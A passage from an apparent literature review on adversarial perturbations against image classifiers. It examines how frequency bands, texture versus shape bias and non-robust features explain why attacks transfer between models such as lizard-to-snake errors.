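Bernhard, Moellic and colleagues (2021), in *Impact of Spatial Frequency Based Constraints on Adversarial Robustness*, filtered the training images instead of the perturbations. They used CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), both 32 pixels wide, and Small ImageNet, a set of 224-pixel photographs that they grouped into ten broad classes. Their low-pass filter with cut-off *i* keeps only the central square of 2*i* by 2*i* lowest-frequency Fourier coefficients, and their high-pass filter removes that square. Each model trained on filtered images kept its filter as a first layer, so it could accept unfiltered images.

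The researchers then computed perturbations on a regular model and tested them on the filtered models, and did the reverse. They limited the perturbations to 0.03 of the brightness range, or about 8/255. On all three collections, transfer fell in both directions as the low-pass filter became stronger.

Part of this drop in transfer from the regular model to a low-pass model occurs because the victim's filter removes much of the perturbation before it reaches the network. The reverse direction is more informative because the regular victim has no such filter. Perturbations computed on a CIFAR-10 model with a cut-off of 6 lay mostly in low frequencies, yet perturbations still transferred less as the surrogate's band narrowed.

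Perturbations made on the regular model fooled the high-pass models about equally well at every cut-off, reducing their accuracy on perturbed images to about 10% on CIFAR-10, 20% on SVHN and 50% on Small ImageNet. Perturbations made on the high-pass models transferred less well to the regular model as the filter removed more low frequencies. On Small ImageNet, this transfer was already poor at a cut-off of 5, which removes only 100 of the 50,176 coefficients in each colour channel. Those 100 include the average brightness and the lowest frequencies, where photographs have much of their energy.

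Bernhard and colleagues concluded that an effective perturbation has to use a wide part of the spectrum. This agrees with what Sharma and colleagues found for undefended networks, and it counts against any account in which transfer depends on a single band. But there may be another explanation, because transfer is weaker between models with less similar decision boundaries, and a model trained on heavily filtered images probably has unusual boundaries whichever frequencies the filter removed. Models trained on images with randomly chosen frequencies removed would have been a useful control.

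The results also differed between datasets, which limits any general claim. The regular SVHN model was sensitive to low-frequency noise but hardly to high-frequency noise, while the regular CIFAR-10 model was sensitive to both. Bernhard and colleagues then trained models on ordinary pictures with a penalty for differences between the output for a picture and the output for its low-pass version. On SVHN, the best of these models classified 41% of perturbed images correctly when the attacker knew the model's weights. On CIFAR-10 and Small ImageNet, the same penalty gave no protection. House-number digits are legible from their coarse strokes, whereas the information about animals and vehicles is spread over more frequencies.

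#### How much each band says about the class

In *A Fourier Perspective of Feature Extraction and Adversarial Robustness* (IJCAI 2024), Zhang, Luo and colleagues measured how much class information each frequency band contains in full-sized photographs. They trained a separate MobileNet from scratch on each of several bands of ImageNet photographs and compared these networks with one trained on unfiltered photographs, which was 73.2% accurate. They also attacked the network trained on unfiltered photographs with perturbations aimed at one band at a time. The table gives the accuracies, with each band's limits measured in waves across the picture.

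| Band | Ordinary network, filtered photographs | Network trained on that band | Ordinary network, attack in that band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | 11.4% | 58.6% | 17.5% |
| 15–30 | 0.4% | 59.3% | 4.8% |
| 60–75 | 0.2% | 58.7% | 3.6% |
| 105–120 | 0.1% | 52.8% | 6.8% |

A network trained only on frequencies of 60 to 75 cycles per image was as accurate as one trained only on the lowest frequencies, although people can barely recognise anything in the high-frequency pictures. Most classes were also about equally hard to classify in every band. If this holds for the classes in the 2021 experiment, related classes could share useful features at any frequency, and the surrogate and the victim would not need to rely on the same band.

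The attacks in the last column used the attacked network itself, so they do not measure transfer. Perturbations in any one of the four bands ruined the ordinary network's accuracy. The lowest band looks the weakest, but it is also the smallest, with about a third as many coefficients as the next band and about a ninth as many as the 60–75 band. The attack also keeps only the sign of each pixel's change, which spreads some of the perturbation outside the intended band.

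### When low and high frequencies conflict

Ordinary photographs rarely show which frequency band a classifier relies on, because all the bands come from the same object. Zhang, Benz and colleagues made the bands conflict by using hybrid images, which combine the low frequencies of one photograph with the high frequencies of another. People usually recognise the photograph that supplied the low frequencies. The researchers tested a normally trained VGG19 on the two parts separately and then combined, at four cut-off frequencies, given here in cycles per image.

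| Cut-off | Fast waves alone | Slow waves alone | Hybrid: label of the fast part | Hybrid: label of the slow part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 23.1% | 16.1% | 16.0% | 0.9% |
| 10 | 31.1% | 10.6% | 20.4% | 0.5% |
| 8 | 41.8% | 6.1% | 26.5% | 0.3% |
| 6 | 53.3% | 3.0% | 34.3% | 0.2% |

The first row gives the fairest comparison because the network was almost equally accurate on the two parts when each was shown alone. In the hybrids, its accuracy on the high-frequency part fell to about 69% of that level, and its accuracy on the low-frequency part fell to about 5%.

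With a cut-off of 12 waves across a 224-pixel image, the low-frequency part contains only waves at least about 19 pixels long. The high-frequency part includes most outlines, thin limbs and medium-sized markings as well as fur and scales, so this result does not show that texture matters more than shape.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues similarly argue that a normally trained network bases its decisions on low frequencies and turns to higher ones when the low ones are not enough to decide, but that the higher ones prevail when the two conflict. Several observations support the first part of this claim. Networks trained on ordinary photographs lost accuracy sharply when the lowest frequencies were removed, and one of them, a MobileNetV3-Large, classified 115 of the 1,000 classes with more than 70% accuracy using only frequencies of up to 30 cycles per image.

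To test the second part, the researchers perturbed pictures that the network could classify correctly from low frequencies alone, then low-pass filtered the perturbed pictures at a series of cut-offs. With only low frequencies present, the network still gave the correct label with high confidence. As the cut-off rose and higher frequencies returned, it switched to the wrong label. Perturbations confined to low frequencies disturbed the network's response to all bands, while perturbations confined to high frequencies hardly affected its response to low ones. The published curves cover only a handful of pictures, so they illustrate the effect more than they measure it.

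This asymmetry matters for explaining transfer because a smooth perturbation can cause an error by changing how the network processes fine detail. If a low-frequency perturbation towards "spider" made a victim model predict "beetle", that alone would not prove that the model had responded to a coarse shape.

### Smooth perturbations and transformer victims

The most successful recent transfer attack of this kind produces mainly low-frequency perturbations without a frequency mask. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses a picture into a small grid of numbers and the other rebuilds the picture from that grid. The attacker changes the compressed numbers until the rebuilt picture misleads the surrogate. Small changes to these numbers mostly produce smooth changes in the picture. Averaged over 100 images, the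 perturbations had a larger share of their energy in low frequencies than those of any other method tested.

The table compares the untargeted success rates of this attack and P2FA, a strong attack that changes pixels directly. It averages the published rates separately for the four convolutional victim models other than the surrogate and for four victim models that the paper classes as vision transformers.

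| Surrogate | Convolutional victims: P2FA / latent attack | Transformer victims: P2FA / latent attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.5% / 90.9% | 68.1% / 86.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 98.0% / 91.2% | 80.9% / 91.7% |
| VGG-16 | 80.9% / 99.3% | 46.0% / 97.2% |

With the two ResNets as surrogates, the latent attack's smoother perturbations did worse than P2FA's against undefended convolutional networks and better against transformers. The result for convolutional networks matches the older finding that low frequencies bring no advantage between undefended convolutional models. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, however, the latent attack did far better against both kinds of victim. Against five defences, including adversarial training and networks that clean the picture first, the latent attack averaged 70.8% with the ResNet-50 surrogate, while the best competing attack averaged 47.9%. This again agrees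 with Sharma and colleagues.

Shaar and colleagues attribute the gains to low-frequency structure that different architectures share. Their experiment doesn't isolate frequency, and the comparison was probably uneven. The attack enforces its limit of 16/255 only through a penalty, so perturbations can exceed it. For the ResNet-50 surrogate, the paper reports an average PSNR (a measure of pixel error) of 22.26 decibels, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of nearly 20 brightness steps. The maximum within the limit is 16. The changes were also visible, as eight participants judged 19.0% of the altered pictures to be originals, compared with 91.5% of clean pictures.

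Periodically smoothing the changes to the compressed numbers, which removes high frequencies, lowered average success from 96.8% to 82.0%. This seems to contradict the paper's explanation, but the smoothing also roughly halved the energy of the total change to the picture, so success may have fallen because the perturbation was smaller. Testing the effect of frequency would require rescaling the smoothed perturbations to their original strength.

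### Fine detail as a shared weakness

Liang and Pun (2026), in *Fast Preemptive Robustification*, looked for what perturbations computed on different classifiers have in common. They computed a perturbation of one photograph on each of ten classifiers, including convolutional networks and transformers, and averaged the ten perturbations. They then compared the average with the photograph's fine detail, extracted with a Laplacian filter. This filter compares each pixel with its eight neighbours, so its output is large at edges and in fine texture and close to zero in smooth areas.

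With a single classifier, the perturbation was almost unrelated to the photograph's fine detail. With ten classifiers and many attack steps, the magnitude of the cosine similarity between the two rose to about 0.2, and to nearly 0.3 in the fifth of the image with the strongest detail. Liang and Pun describe the relation as negative, which means the shared part of the perturbations tends to weaken fine detail by darkening pixels that are brighter than their surroundings and brightening those that are darker.

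If that is right, strengthening an image's detail before an attack should make the attack less likely to transfer. Liang and Pun slightly sharpened images before an attacker perturbed them. On average, this reduced the success rate of untargeted transfer attacks by 12.7% and lowered the rate for targeted attacks from 10.7% to 4.1%. Accuracy on unperturbed images changed by 1.5% at the strongest setting.

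The result links high frequencies with transfer more directly than most, because it covers what ten models share and includes attacks on unseen models. But the link is partial, since a cosine similarity of 0.2 means that the photograph's fine detail accounts for about 4% of the averaged perturbation's energy. Liang and Pun did not compare the perturbation with the photograph's coarse structure in the same way. Sharpening could also protect a picture simply by giving the classifier stronger evidence for the correct label.

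Most importantly, comparing a perturbation with the photograph's own detail shows only whether the attack weakens features already present. Inkawhich and colleagues proposed that perturbations succeed by adding features of a proxy class, such as scales. An attack could do both, for example by weakening the fur in a picture of a monkey and adding a pattern that a victim model associates with snakes.

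### Why the results disagree

Part of the disagreement is about words. Each group chose its own cut-off, and the table converts some of them to a common scale.

| Experiment | Band | Waves across the picture | Pixels per wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, ImageNet, 128 frequencies | low | up to 64 | 4.7 or more |
| Sharma and colleagues, CIFAR-10, 16 frequencies | low | up to 8 | 4 or more |
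| Bernhard and colleagues, CIFAR-10, cut-off 6 | low | up to 6 | about 5 or more |
| Zhang, Benz and colleagues, universal perturbations | high | 30 or more | 7.5 or fewer |
| Zhang, Benz and colleagues, hybrid images | low | up to 12 | about 19 or more |

A pattern that repeats every six pixels is "low-frequency" in the first row and "high-frequency" in the fourth. A universal perturbation made of such patterns would therefore support the importance of high frequencies in the fourth row's paper, while an image-specific one would support the importance of low frequencies in the first row's paper.

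Image size also makes the frequency bands harder to compare. The low bands in the first three rows are similar in pixels, but not relative to the size of the object. In a photograph 299 pixels wide, 64 waves across the picture can represent whiskers or the links of a chain. A CIFAR-10 picture has room for only 16 waves, so by that measure its entire spectrum lies inside the ImageNet "low" band. Restricting the spectrum further removes information about the object's outline, which may be why low-pass perturbations only lost strength on CIFAR-10.

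Experiments can also disagree because attacks divide their energy differently between frequency bands. Suppose an unrestricted perturbation spreads its energy evenly over all frequencies, roughly as Bernhard and colleagues observed for a regular CIFAR-10 model. The lowest 128 of 299 frequencies in each direction then receive 18% of the energy. A perturbation confined to those frequencies, with the same total energy, has about 5.5 times as much energy there and about 2.3 times the amplitude. Its success shows how effective the band can be when it receives all the energy, but not how much the band contributes to an unrestricted perturbation, such as those of the 2021 experiment.

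Defences affect which frequency band is most effective for an attack, because they block some perturbations better than others. Adversarial training protects a network mainly against the perturbations used in training, and denoisers remove fine noise more easily than smooth changes. A low-frequency attack can therefore do well against a defended model even if low frequencies have no special importance to classifiers in general.

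Architecture probably matters too, though there is less evidence for it. With the two ResNets as surrogates, the latent attack beat P2FA only against transformers, and with the VGG-16 its lead was larger against transformers than against convolutional networks. An ordinary attack on a convolutional surrogate may produce fine patterns that have little effect on a transformer. However, the attacks compared also differed in perturbation size and method. This uncertainty matters less for the 2021 results, because all the surrogates and victims in the tests with 15 classes each were convolutional.

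### Evidence about related classes

Sharma, Bernhard, Shaar, and Liang and Pun all tested transfer between surrogate and victim models that had the same classes. None of them counted how often the victim's errors fell in a class related to the target class. Two other results are more relevant to transfer between related classes.

In the first experiment, Zhang, Luo and colleagues filtered clean photographs from six of ImageNet's spider classes and gave them to two networks, a MobileNetV3-Large and a Swin transformer. When only low frequencies remained, the networks classified the pictures as barn spiders. As the researchers restored the high frequencies, the labels changed to the correct species. They concluded that these classes have the same low-frequency features and that the networks use high-frequency features to tell them apart.

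This supports the low-frequency half of the 2021 suggestion, at least for very closely related classes, since a classifier can fail to distinguish two kinds of spider by their coarse appearance. However, these networks may simply tend to label any blurred spider-like shape "barn spider", and a few example pictures are not enough to rule this out.

The result gives less support to the high-frequency half of the explanation, because fine detail separated the related classes. But these networks had learned to tell the six classes apart, and coarse appearance was evidently not enough for that. A victim model without a spider class never had to learn which details distinguish a spider from a beetle, so it might treat a glossy or hairy surface as evidence for "beetle", even though a network trained on both would use that surface to separate them.

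The second result, from Wujunde's *Generating adversarial examples in the harsh conditions* (2019), concerns fooling images, which are artificial pictures that mean nothing to people but that a network assigns to a class with high confidence. Wujunde made them on a VGG19, mostly for the class "starfish", and tested them on four other ImageNet networks and on Clarifai.com, a commercial service with its own list of labels. Without any restriction, the method produced fine noise, which the other networks labelled "starfish" in only 1% or 2% of cases and Clarifai in none. The most successful smooth images came from a small network that calculates a colour for each position in the picture. The other networks labelled these "starfish" in 91% to 96% of cases, and Clarifai did so in 86%.

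Wujunde reports that Clarifai assigned the low-frequency images to "targeted or related classes". This is the only one of these experiments in which an image made for one class on a surrogate model received a related label from a victim model with different classes. However, the paper doesn't count the related labels separately, and a fooling image is a whole picture, so the limits on a perturbation don't apply to it. The smoother images also differed from the noise in ways other than frequency. For example, Wujunde rotated, scaled and shifted some of them during the search, which can improve transfer at any frequency.

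Smoothness alone was probably not responsible. One of the methods used the same kind of position-to-colour network but found its images by evolutionary search instead of following the VGG19's gradient, and those images transferred in at most 1% of cases.

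## Whether classifiers rely on texture

Shared scales can only explain why perturbations towards "lizard" produce "snake" if the victim model uses scales to recognise snakes. Inkawhich and colleagues relied on earlier experiments for the idea that networks favour textures, and later work has challenged the most influential of these experiments.

### The evidence available in 2021

In *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, Jo and Bengio (2017) asked why convolutional networks classify new photographs very well, yet tiny perturbations fool them. They proposed that the networks learn superficial patterns that the training and test photographs happen to share, instead of the concepts behind the labels. Such patterns would work on ordinary test photographs but fail once a perturbation destroyed them.

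They tested this by making two altered copies of CIFAR-10. One copy kept only low frequencies, up to 11 waves across the picture. For the other, they picked about a tenth of the frequencies at random and removed the same ones from every picture. They judged that people could still easily recognise the objects in both copies. They then trained a 200-layer network on each version and tested each network on all the versions. The table gives the error rates.

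| Training images | Tested on unfiltered images | Tested on low frequencies only | Tested with a random tenth removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 5.2% | 23.4% | 11.3% |
| Low frequencies only | 6.4% | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| Random tenth removed | 6.5% | 34.2% | 5.9% |
| All three versions | 5.4% | 7.3% | 6.3% |

A network trained on only one version of the images always did much worse on at least one of the others, by up to 28 percentage points. On photographs of house numbers, the largest gap was about 8 points. A network with 92 layers had similar gaps, so extra depth didn't help much. Training on all three versions nearly closed the gaps, but Jo and Bengio doubted that this taught the network anything more abstract.

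These results concern frequencies and provide little evidence about texture. The random filter removed both low and high frequencies and still doubled the ordinary network's error rate, so the network was not sensitive only to fine detail. The second row even counts in favour of low frequencies, because a network trained without the highest frequencies mislabelled only 6.4% of ordinary photographs.

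In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) directly tested whether classifiers rely on texture. They gave objects the texture of other objects using style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another. In their best-known example, a ResNet-50 labelled a cat with elephant skin as "Indian elephant" with a probability of 63.9%.

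They made 1,280 such images from photographs of objects and textures in 16 everyday categories, such as bear, bottle, car and knife. Four networks had classified all the original photographs correctly, so a network that ignored the cat's shape in the repainted image had recognised the cat in the original. Ten people saw the same images for a fraction of a second each and chose a category. The instructions they were given favoured neither shape nor texture.

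### How the mixed-image test scores texture

The score compares only two kinds of answer, those that match the texture and those that match the shape. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) writes it as

$$\text{texture bias} = \frac{N_{\text{texture}}}{N_{\text{shape}} + N_{\text{texture}}}$$

where each *N* counts the images that received that label. Shape bias is the remainder. By this measure people chose shape 95.9% of the time. The networks mostly chose texture: 57.1% for AlexNet, 68.8% for GoogLeNet, 77.9% for ResNet-50 and 82.8% for VGG-16.

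The texture-bias formula leaves out answers that match neither texture nor shape. Suppose a network labels 30 of 100 mixed images by texture, 10 by shape and 60 as something else. Its texture bias is 75%, although it used texture for only 30% of the labels. This matters in practice because Geirhos and colleagues note that a substantial fraction of their images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise.

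Geirhos and colleagues traced the preference for texture to the training photographs. They restyled every ImageNet image to look like a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer indicated the class, and trained a ResNet-50 on these images. Its shape bias was 81%, compared with 22% for a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs.

They also tested networks that can only combine evidence from small patches, without using the patches' relative positions. With 9-by-9-pixel patches, such a network still placed the correct ImageNet class among its five most likely labels for 70.0% of ordinary photographs. When they trained and tested it on the repainted photographs, the figure was 10.0%. Small local patterns are therefore enough to classify much of ImageNet, so training on it puts limited pressure on a network to learn whole outlines.

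The finding probably applies in part to the 2021 models, since Geirhos and colleagues report similar texture preferences for three of the same architectures (ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121). But their networks had learned 1,000 narrow classes, whereas the 2021 models learned 15 broad ones. A coat pattern helps to tell a jaguar from a tiger, but it is a less reliable guide to "big cat", which combines spotted, striped and plain animals. The 16 categories of the mixed-image test also include no reptile, so the test did not measure responses to scales.

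### The mimic octopus

Texture and shape can also conflict in natural images. The mimic octopus copies the banding of a sea snake but not its shape, and *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (Casper, Nadeau et al., 2021) reports that a ResNet-50 labelled a photograph of the octopus "sea snake". The paper uses the photograph to introduce artificial attacks that add features a person can describe.

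The case resembles the texture account of lizards and snakes, because a skin pattern shared by two kinds of animal appears to determine the label. But one photograph cannot show how often this happens, or whether the bands were the cause. ImageNet has no octopus class, so the network had no correct label to choose, just as the 2021 victim models had none for a clean photograph of a lizard. It might have chosen "sea snake" even for a plain octopus in the same pose, because an octopus's arm is also long, thin and flexible, and the sea floor around it is a likely background for a sea snake.

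Measuring the effect of the pattern would require many photographs of banded and plain octopuses in similar poses and places, and a count of how often each group received the label. Even a clear difference would be evidence only about bands, which are much broader than scales and so lower in frequency.

### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) dispute the earlier paper's claim in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. Their main objection is that the mixed-image test measures which cue determines the label when two conflict, and a network can need a different cue to recognise an object. A network might label a cat with elephant skin "elephant" and still recognise a cat with its fur smoothed away. The same caution applies to hybrid images, in which two frequency bands conflict.

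Critics also found faults in the original study's images and procedure. Style transfer copies colours and pieces of outline along with texture. It also spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so the texture's class takes up more of the picture than the shape's class. This favours texture in a network that adds up local evidence from the whole image. The human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed each category's silhouette, which may have nudged them towards shape.

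Part of the disagreement is about what "texture" means. Geirhos and colleagues define it as a region whose statistics stay the same throughout, so a crowd of bottles counts as a "bottle texture" even though it contains many complete bottle outlines. Burgert and colleagues restrict texture to repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, and count the outlines of parts as local shape.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* makes a similar criticism of the images. It gives examples in which the supposed texture contains contours of the object it came from, so a classifier scored as using texture may be responding to shape.

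#### Design and results

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They disrupted shape by cutting each image into squares and shuffling them. A 3×3 grid, with squares about 75 pixels wide, breaks up the whole object but leaves many parts intact. A 6×6 grid, with squares about 37 pixels wide, breaks up the parts too. They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths small variations but mostly preserves strong edges. They removed colour by converting the images to greyscale.

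The images were 800 photographs in the same 16 categories. Twenty people saw each image for 200 milliseconds and chose from a list of category names instead of icons. The table gives the remaining accuracy as a share of accuracy on the original images.

| Observer or model | Whole shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
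| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| MobileNetV3 | 79.5% | 21.7% | 76.1% | 85.9% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP (ViT) | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The basic ResNet-50 kept about four fifths of its accuracy when the images' texture was weakened, but just over a quarter when their parts were shuffled. Burgert and colleagues concluded that it relies mainly on local shape, and that the mixed-image results may have reflected this. The 6×6 shuffle is strong evidence that fine texture alone is not enough for such a network. The shuffle leaves patches of fur or scales intact inside squares 37 pixels wide, so a network that needed only fine texture would have kept most of its accuracy.

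#### How far the comparison can go

The shuffle was more severe than the bilateral filter. When Burgert and colleagues tested nearly identical settings on their images, the filter left 52% of the texture (an average of local contrast and high-frequency energy), while the shuffle left 18% of the shape (an average of two edge comparisons). A stronger filter might have reduced the network's performance more. The experiment therefore shows only that the network can cope with about half the usual texture, not that it barely uses texture.

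Shuffling also adds straight lines where the squares meet. In a control experiment, Burgert and colleagues drew only these lines on unshuffled photographs. With an 8×8 grid, the basic ResNet-50 kept 54.0% of its accuracy with the lines alone and 6.9% with the full shuffle. The lines also interrupt contours, so some of their effect may count as disrupted shape. Still, the lines could account for a good part of the loss in the table, which has no matching control for its 6×6 grid.

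The choice of photographs may also have affected the results. Most were the ones that a ResNet-50 had recognised with the greatest confidence, and such photographs probably contain several cues that are each enough for recognition. In a separate test on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, a ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy when texture was weakened and 24% when local shape was disrupted. Local shape mattered more than texture for 88.0% of the classes, but an average loss of 38% from only weakening texture is not small.

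Reptiles may be among the exceptions. Burgert and colleagues list six examples of classes with unusually high reliance on texture, including the sidewinder (a rattlesnake) and the American alligator. They chose these as representative outliers and did not publish an average for snakes or lizards. The list is a hint that scales may matter more for snakes than texture does for a typical class. The bilateral filter may also understate the role of a snake's markings, because it preserves the strong edges of bold blotches and bands.

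#### Transformers and models trained with language

The results don't divide neatly between convolutional networks and transformers. The ViT in the table is very close to the ResNet-50 with modern training, which used more varied image alterations and a longer schedule. But modern training does not always help, since EfficientNet, another convolutional network with a modern training recipe, kept only 24.0% of its accuracy when local shape was disrupted. The behaviour of the 2021 victim models would likewise depend on both their architecture and how Inkawhich and colleagues trained them.

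CLIP, trained on images with captions, came closest to people. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) also links language with shape. Standard vision models mostly classified small mixed images by texture, while models trained with guidance from language relied markedly more on shape. The agreement about language is useful because the two experiments used different tests. The finding about standard models is less informative because it comes from the kind of mixed image that Burgert and colleagues criticise.

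### Object texture and how easily an image is attacked

A classifier's use of texture could also show in which photographs resist attack. Liang, Liu and Pun (2026), in *OTI*, propose a measure called object texture intensity, which needs only the image and an approximate outline of its main object:

$$\mathrm{OTI}(x) = \frac{1}{CHW}\,\big\|\,\mathrm{object}(x) \odot (f * x)\,\big\|_1$$

Here *f* is a Sobel filter, which compares neighbouring pixels and gives a large value where brightness changes sharply. The map object(*x*) is 1 on the object and 0 on the background, so multiplying by it discards the background. The formula then sums the absolute values and divides by the number of values in the image (*C* colour channels, *H* rows and *W* columns).

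Both a larger object and stronger detail raise the score. An object that covers half the picture with an average filter value of 10 has a score of 5, as does one that covers a quarter of the picture with an average of 20.

Liang and colleagues ranked ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs by this score. Untargeted attacks on the lowest-scoring tenth transferred 13.39 percentage points more often than attacks on randomly chosen photographs, averaged over several attack methods and victim models. The gain was 6.79 points for targeted attacks and 12.24 points for victim models with adversarial training. Photographs with small or faintly textured objects are therefore easier to attack on average, but the score does not reliably predict the result for a single image.

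Some of the untargeted gain may not come from the attack. As written, the paper's formula for success counts any wrong label on a perturbed image, even if the victim model had also mislabelled the clean image. Such mistakes are probably more common with small, faint objects. This is less of a concern for the targeted results, because a mistake on a clean image would rarely match the target.

The result is also only partly about texture. Object area alone generally predicted success better than whole-image texture alone, although the combined score predicted it better than either. A Sobel filter also responds to outlines as well as surface patterns, and Burgert and colleagues use the same filter to measure how much shape an altered image preserves. A high score could therefore come from scaly skin or from a large object with many clear contours.

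The score's main limitation is that it describes a single image and contains no information about a target class. A furry monkey and a scaly fish can have the same score, and it can't be used to predict whether the wrong label will be "snake" or "train". The score may help predict whether a photograph of a monkey loses its original label. Explaining why perturbations towards "lizard" so often lead to "snake" would require comparing the textures of lizards and snakes, which the score does not do.

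### What texture use would imply for lizards and snakes

Scales can explain the lizard and snake result only if the victim uses scaly skin as evidence for "snake", lizards have the kind of skin pattern it uses, and a small perturbation can reproduce enough of that pattern. Experiments on texture preference mostly test the first condition. Even a victim that depends heavily on scales could label these images "snake" for another reason, such as a long body.

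The evidence that classifiers rely on texture is mixed. Ordinary convolutional networks often classify by texture when it conflicts with shape, and texture seems to matter more than usual for the sidewinder class. But the 2021 victim models had only one reptile class, so they could have separated snakes from dogs, trains and clothing without using scales. Attacking a victim model trained on repainted photographs, like the ResNet-50 with a shape bias of 81%, would help test whether scales cause the transfer. If they do, perturbations towards "lizard" should produce "snake" less often on that model than on an ordinary one, while transfer between related classes that share little texture should change less.

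People see scales on both lizards and snakes, but a network may represent the two skins differently. Testing the 2021 victim models on patches of lizard skin would show whether they label the patches as snakes. Geirhos and colleagues used similar texture photographs, many of which show only a patch of an animal's skin or fur, and a ResNet-50 labelled one patch of elephant skin "Indian elephant" with a probability of 81.4%.

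The Test 1 surrogates also had to distinguish lizards from fish and turtles, which have scales too. A perturbation towards "lizard" might therefore emphasise a feature more specific to lizards, even if the victim would have responded to scales.

Adding a texture to an image is harder when each pixel can change only slightly. Style transfer repaints the entire picture, and the octopus really has bands, but within a limit of 16/255 an attacker can add at most 32 levels of contrast between neighbouring pixels, an eighth of the full range. That is enough to draw a faint pattern of scales over a photograph of a monkey, but the classifier would have to respond to the scales despite the much stronger texture of the fur.

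*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (Bhattad, Chong and colleagues, 2019) altered photographs by adding texture from other images. These textural changes fooled three networks and transferred to other models better than the attacks used for comparison. However, they were larger than the changes made by existing attacks, by the usual measures of size, so their success doesn't establish that a usable pattern of scales fits within the 16/255 limit.

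## Whether perturbations carry features of another class

Both halves of the explanation assume that a perturbation towards "lizard" adds something lizard-like to a picture, such as a long body or a pattern of scales. A wrong label can't confirm this, because a perturbation can also cause errors by weakening the evidence for the correct label. Some researchers have therefore trained new models on perturbed pictures, and others have averaged or magnified the perturbations to see whether people could recognise anything in them.

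### Training a model on relabelled pictures

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that perturbations work by changing non-robust features. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. For two classes with labels *y* = +1 and −1, they distinguish two properties:

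$$\text{useful: } \mathbb{E}\left[y\, f(x)\right] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \text{robustly useful: } \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta \in \Delta} y\, f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

Suppose *y f*(*x*) averages 0.3. If the worst perturbation in Δ, the set of permitted perturbations, lowers the average by 0.1, the average stays positive at 0.2 and the feature is robust. If the perturbation lowers the average by 0.5, to −0.2, the feature is non-robust and then indicates the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards a classifier for using either kind of feature.

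To test whether perturbations contain useful features, Ilyas and colleagues used an ordinary ResNet-50 to perturb each training picture towards another class, then relabelled the picture as that class. For example, a picture of a cat might be labelled "deer". The root-mean-square change was at most about two brightness steps out of 255, so people would still see a cat. The researchers then trained a new model on the relabelled pictures and tested it on unperturbed pictures with correct labels.

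They chose the new labels in two ways. One version gave each picture a random class, and the other used a fixed rule that labeled every cat "deer", every deer "dog", and so on. The table gives the new models' accuracy on ordinary test pictures.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class and relabelled | 63.3% | 87.9% |
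| Perturbed by the fixed rule and relabelled | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would be right 10% of the time. (Restricted ImageNet has nine broad classes, but 118 of its 203 original ImageNet classes are dogs, so its figures may depend heavily on dogs.)

The fixed rule is the harder test, because the visible animal reliably predicts the wrong label. A model that learned to label cat shapes "deer" would mislabel real cats. The new model's accuracy of 43.7% means that it often relied on the perturbation instead, and that what it learned from perturbations towards "deer" helped it recognise real deer.

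Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, found that robust features could explain part of the result with random labels. A small perturbation can't reverse a robust feature, but it can shift it slightly towards the new class, and a model can learn from many such shifts. Goh trained a simple classifier on ten robust features alone. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 23.5% after training on the randomly relabelled pictures, but only 6.8%, below chance, after training on those relabelled by the fixed rule. Goh considered 23.5% a weak lower bound for the effect. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accepted the point and said they had created the fixed-rule version partly to rule out such leakage.

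The 2021 explanation allows the added features to be robust. A spider outline too faint for people to notice could be a small shift in a robust feature, and Goh's result suggests that perturbations can contain such shifts.

Another objection, from Wallace's *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (2019), was that the new model might only be copying the old one. Engstrom and colleagues replied that the test also works when the two models have different architectures, so the new model can't be copying weights. It could be copying the old model's features, but they regard this as a restatement of their own hypothesis, because features that were useless on real pictures would not have produced an accurate model.

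#### From useful features to transfer

Ilyas and colleagues inferred that perturbations transfer because models trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features. This would also explain Tramèr and colleagues' finding that two models share many of the directions in which they are vulnerable.

To check the inference, they trained five architectures on pictures perturbed using a ResNet-50 and the fixed rule. The ResNet-50's perturbations transferred most often to normally trained versions of the architectures that had learned most from these pictures. This fits the idea that transfer depends on how readily a victim uses the surrogate's features, but five architectures are a small sample, and some may learn better than others from any data.

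### Perturbations that fool only one model

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built perturbations that fool a model without containing features from which another model can learn. The method uses the network under attack, *f*, and ten more networks, $f_1$ to $f_{10}$, trained on the same pictures from different random starting weights. It minimises

$$L(f, x', y_{target}) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y)$$

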